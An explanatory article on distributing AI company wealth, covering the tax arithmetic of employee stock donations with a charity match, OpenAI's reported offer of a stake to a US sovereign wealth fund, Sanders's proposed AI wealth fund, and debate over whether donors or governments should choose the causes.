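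Suppose an employee has $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing, and pays 35 percent tax on gains and 45 percent on other income. These rates are hypothetical, but close to what a rich Californian pays. If the employee sold the stock, they would keep $650,000. If they gave it to charity and deducted its full value, they would save $450,000 in tax on other income, so the gift would cost them $200,000. The government would collect up to $800,000 less. If the three-for-one match also applies, charities get $4 million in total.

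This example is close to the best case. The law caps the deduction at a fraction of the donor's income each year, so a founder giving away $16 billion could deduct only part of it. The government also loses no tax on the gain if the donor would never have sold the shares.

Longterm Wiki explains that giving shares before a company lists brings a smaller tax deduction than giving the same shares afterwards at the full market price. The timing doesn't change the tax avoided on the gain. On taxes alone, Anthropic's staff had a reason to wait. But someone who gave early couldn't change their mind after becoming rich, and Longterm Wiki argues that this commitment and the match matter more than the tax difference.

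### Giving the public a stake

Altman has proposed that the public own shares directly. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he had suggested giving 5 percent of OpenAI to an American sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that other leading AI companies would give similar stakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5 percent and reports that the company had been talking to White House officials for more than a year.

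OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its shares to a US sovereign wealth fund, according to *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026). President Trump confirmed that he had discussed ways to make the public a partner in AI companies. The talks were still at an early stage, and any deal would probably need Congress's approval. In April, OpenAI had published a policy paper proposing a public fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt their technology. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, so that people without savings would also gain from AI.

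Five percent of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. If a fund held that stake and paid out 4 percent of its value annually, each person would get about $5 a year. Even if every large AI company joined, people who lost their jobs to AI could not live on the payments.

If OpenAI gave the government newly issued shares, the OpenAI Foundation would also bear part of the cost. A 22 percent Foundation stake would fall to about 20.9 percent, a loss of more than $9 billion. The Foundation is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but it would in effect be giving this money to one country.

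Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger transfer. On 1 June 2026, he proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half of the AI companies' stock (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Сизов describes a one-off 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on "systemically important" AI companies, including those that build data centres or robots. Companies such as Google and SpaceX, for which AI is only part of the business, could split off their other operations to protect them from the tax.

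Sanders's office called this a $7 trillion fund. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were worth about $0.9 trillion at their valuations that June, so most of the money would have to come from other companies. The total also depends on how much of their business the largest companies could split off. A company like Google, which uses AI in its search engine and advertising, would have a strong incentive to argue that these are not AI businesses.

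### Who should choose the causes?

Donors can act without waiting for Congress, and they can help people who can't vote in the United States. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many donors in the technology industry, told Pollard that the new money is a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. A fund that pays every American $5 a year would do nothing for the poorest people in the world. Some of Anthropic's staff may also support animal welfare, which governments rarely spend much on. A single public fund could make the same mistake with all its money, which is unlikely when thousands of employees choose separately.

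This argument is much stronger for the staff than for the founders or the Public Benefit Fund. Seven people would direct the founders' $112 billion, which is almost a fifth of what all Americans gave to charity in 2025, and Anthropic's board currently controls the fund's $70 billion. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Giving the money away would make the founders less rich, but they would still decide how to spend it.

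The tax rules give the public a further claim, because the government can forgo up to $800,000 in tax when an employee gives away $1 million. Taxpayers therefore fund much of a gift they had no part in choosing. People who lose work because of AI may also want a say in how its profits help them. Voters have some say over a government, which they can remove if it spends the money badly, but not over a donor.

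But public ownership has its own conflict of interest, because a government that accepted the shares would be regulating companies it partly owned. OpenAI made its offer partly to stay on good terms with the administration and avoid political trouble, according to the Financial Times report that Сизов summarises. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, too little to matter much in a federal budget. With Sanders's $7 trillion fund, a 10 percent fall across the industry would cost the public $700 billion, and voters who expected yearly payments from the fund might well oppose the rule.
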